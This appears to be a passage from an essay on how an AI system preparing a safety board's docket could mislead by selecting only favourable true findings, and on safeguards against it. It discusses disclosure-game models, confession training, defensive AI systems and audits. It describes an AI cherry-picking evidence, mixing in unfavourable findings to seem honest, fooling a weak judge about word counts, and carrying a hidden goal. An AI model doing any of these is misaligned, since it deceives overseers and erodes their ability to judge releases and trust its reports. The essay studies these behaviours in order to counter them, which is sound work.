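If readers discounted one-sided material by the right amount, nobody would need to audit it. Economists have a well-known argument that readers should do this. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer assumes that the salesman hides only very unfavourable information, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

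Suppose, for example, that the safety board knows there are forty findings and has time to read them all. If the board counts every missing finding as unfavourable, an agenda setter who wants release gains nothing by hiding an unfavourable finding and weakens its case by hiding a favourable one, so it may as well show all forty.

The docket meets neither of Milgrom's conditions. Full disclosure is impossible because the board has room for only eight findings, and the board may not know how many findings there are. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews later models and identifies a common reason why full disclosure fails. Readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't prove that it has no more. Shin's model, one of these, is close to the docket because the sender holds a set of two-valued signals and can show any subset of them.

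A wary board can still protect itself if it knows exactly how the agenda setter selects. Suppose two thirds of findings are favourable when a system is safe and one third when it is unsafe, and the agenda setter always sends eight favourable findings if the pool contains that many. A pool of forty almost always contains eight if the system is safe, and does so about 98% of the time if it is unsafe. Receiving eight favourable findings should therefore raise the board's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to only 50.5%, whereas a trusting board's would rise to 99.6%. The wary board learns next to nothing from the docket, and if it applied the same discount to an honest agenda setter, it would discard good evidence.

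The board may not know whether its agenda setter is honest or strategic. The same review describes a model by Dziuda in which some senders are honest and others are strategic, and the strategic ones include some unfavourable evidence to pass as honest. The two unfavourable findings in the docket, alongside six favourable ones, could serve this purpose.

People also tend to be less wary than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. The safety board gets no such feedback, because it never sees what the dockets left out. A record of the pool would provide that feedback and also satisfy Milgrom's condition that readers can detect withholding.

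### Asking the AI system what it left out

One proposal would help readers without requiring a full pattern test. Evans and colleagues suggest that users of a truthful AI system ask it follow-up questions, a procedure they call *truthfulness amplification*. A user could ask whether a day of independent research would significantly change her mind, or whether independent auditors would judge that the system had misled her. Evans and colleagues accept that a truthful system could still cherry-pick evidence, but they argue that such questions would reduce the resulting bias.

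The safety board could ask how many of the forty findings count against release. The truthful answer, twenty, would let the board correct for the docket's slant. An act-by-act test would pass the omission, but once the system gives a number, an auditor can check it against the record. Asking why the system chose a particular finding is less useful, because nobody can easily verify the answer.

Tarsney objects that readers of marketing or political messages often can't ask questions, and that other readers may not think to ask the right ones. A capable system might also discourage questions, or give an answer that misleads without being false. The board could avoid some of these problems by sending the same written questions with every docket and asking for numbers. For example, "How many tests found that the system ignored an order to stop?" leaves much less room for a misleading answer than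 "Are there serious concerns?"

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar at OpenAI, where researchers trained a model to follow its main answer with a *confession*, a report on whether the answer met each of its objectives. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, so an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. In one experiment the model learned to fool a weak judge about the word counts of its sentences, but its confessions about these failures became almost 100% accurate.

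The results were less complete elsewhere. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. Those evaluations covered behavior such as following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules and stating facts accurately, so they don't show whether a model would admit to sending a lopsided docket. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related method in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

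Barak and colleagues report two limits that are especially relevant to dockets, and both are reasons to check a model's answers against a separate record. First, models were less likely to confess when they had gone wrong through confusion than when they had misbehaved intentionally. A model that has a habit of putting good news first and hasn't noticed it may be in a similar position. Second, a model might give honest answers only to the questions that people know to ask.

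### Transparency duties and automatic notes

Tarsney also proposes requiring AI-generated content to identify the exact model that produced it and to include the prompt and the full, unedited output. This goes much further than California's existing requirement that some automated accounts identify themselves as bots.

Each of the three duties would help an auditor of dockets. The prompt would show any instruction to report only confirmed results, and the original output would show whether staff had removed findings afterwards. The model's name would let her combine dockets from different boards. If ten boards used the same model, she could collect ten dockets in a month, which would partly solve the problem of rare decisions. But an operator could comply with all three duties without disclosing the pool of documents that the model searched, so dockets would need a fourth duty to disclose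 it.

Tarsney would use the disclosed information in *defensive systems*, AI systems that add missing context to other systems' statements and flag models that regularly mislead. He cites work by Saunders and colleagues in which language models found flaws in summaries, including summaries that people had written to mislead. With access to the pool, a defensive system could add the number of unfavourable findings to the docket. The interface that Smith and colleagues tested reduced the influence of a model with a hidden goal, but it explained manipulative wording and did not supply missing findings.

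He argues that a defensive system could hold its own even against a more capable one, partly because a liar, unlike an honest critic, has to work to keep its statements consistent. This advantage mostly disappears when the agenda setter uses only true findings, since they don't contradict one another. The defensive system would still have another advantage, because the board would probably accept the missing findings once it saw them. It could lose that advantage too if it ran on a model similar to the agenda setter's and also considered those findings unimportant.

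### Open access, random order and audits of feeds

The simplest safeguard is to give the board direct access to the pool. Registers of drug trials apply the same idea on a large scale. The inflation of published antidepressant results was half as large for newer drugs as for older ones, though changes other than registration may have contributed. But people who have access may not use it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a one-sided summary of twelve search results shifted participants' attitudes even though all twelve were on the page.

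Access is more useful if it takes little time. A tally of favourable and unfavourable findings, prepared by someone other than the agenda setter, takes a few seconds to read. The board could also fill half of the docket's eight places by random draw. An agenda setter who filled the other four with favourable findings would then produce, on average, about six favourable findings and two unfavourable ones, instead of eight and none. The board could compare the two halves at every meeting, although a random sample of four is noisy.

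Shuffling the findings would stop the agenda setter from deciding what the board reads first. The order of search results, posts and summaries has influenced people in experiments, but those experiments didn't test shuffling as a safeguard for committees. In the earlier example, a board that stopped reading at 90% would still stop too soon in about 46% of shuffles. Giving each member a different order would help, because members who stopped at different points would probably disagree and see that they needed to read on. Shuffling wouldn't reveal findings that never reached the folder.

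Of these proposals, researchers have tried audits of recommender systems most thoroughly. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed and found a small conservative lean in what the algorithm selected.

For long-time users, that comparison would understate the algorithm's total effect, because the accounts it led them to follow also appear in their chronological feeds. A similar problem would arise if the AI system that prepares the safety board's dockets also recommended which tests to run next. Its recommendations would shape later pools, so a docket could match its pool exactly and still mislead the board. An auditor would also have to compare the recommended tests with those that independent experts would have chosen.
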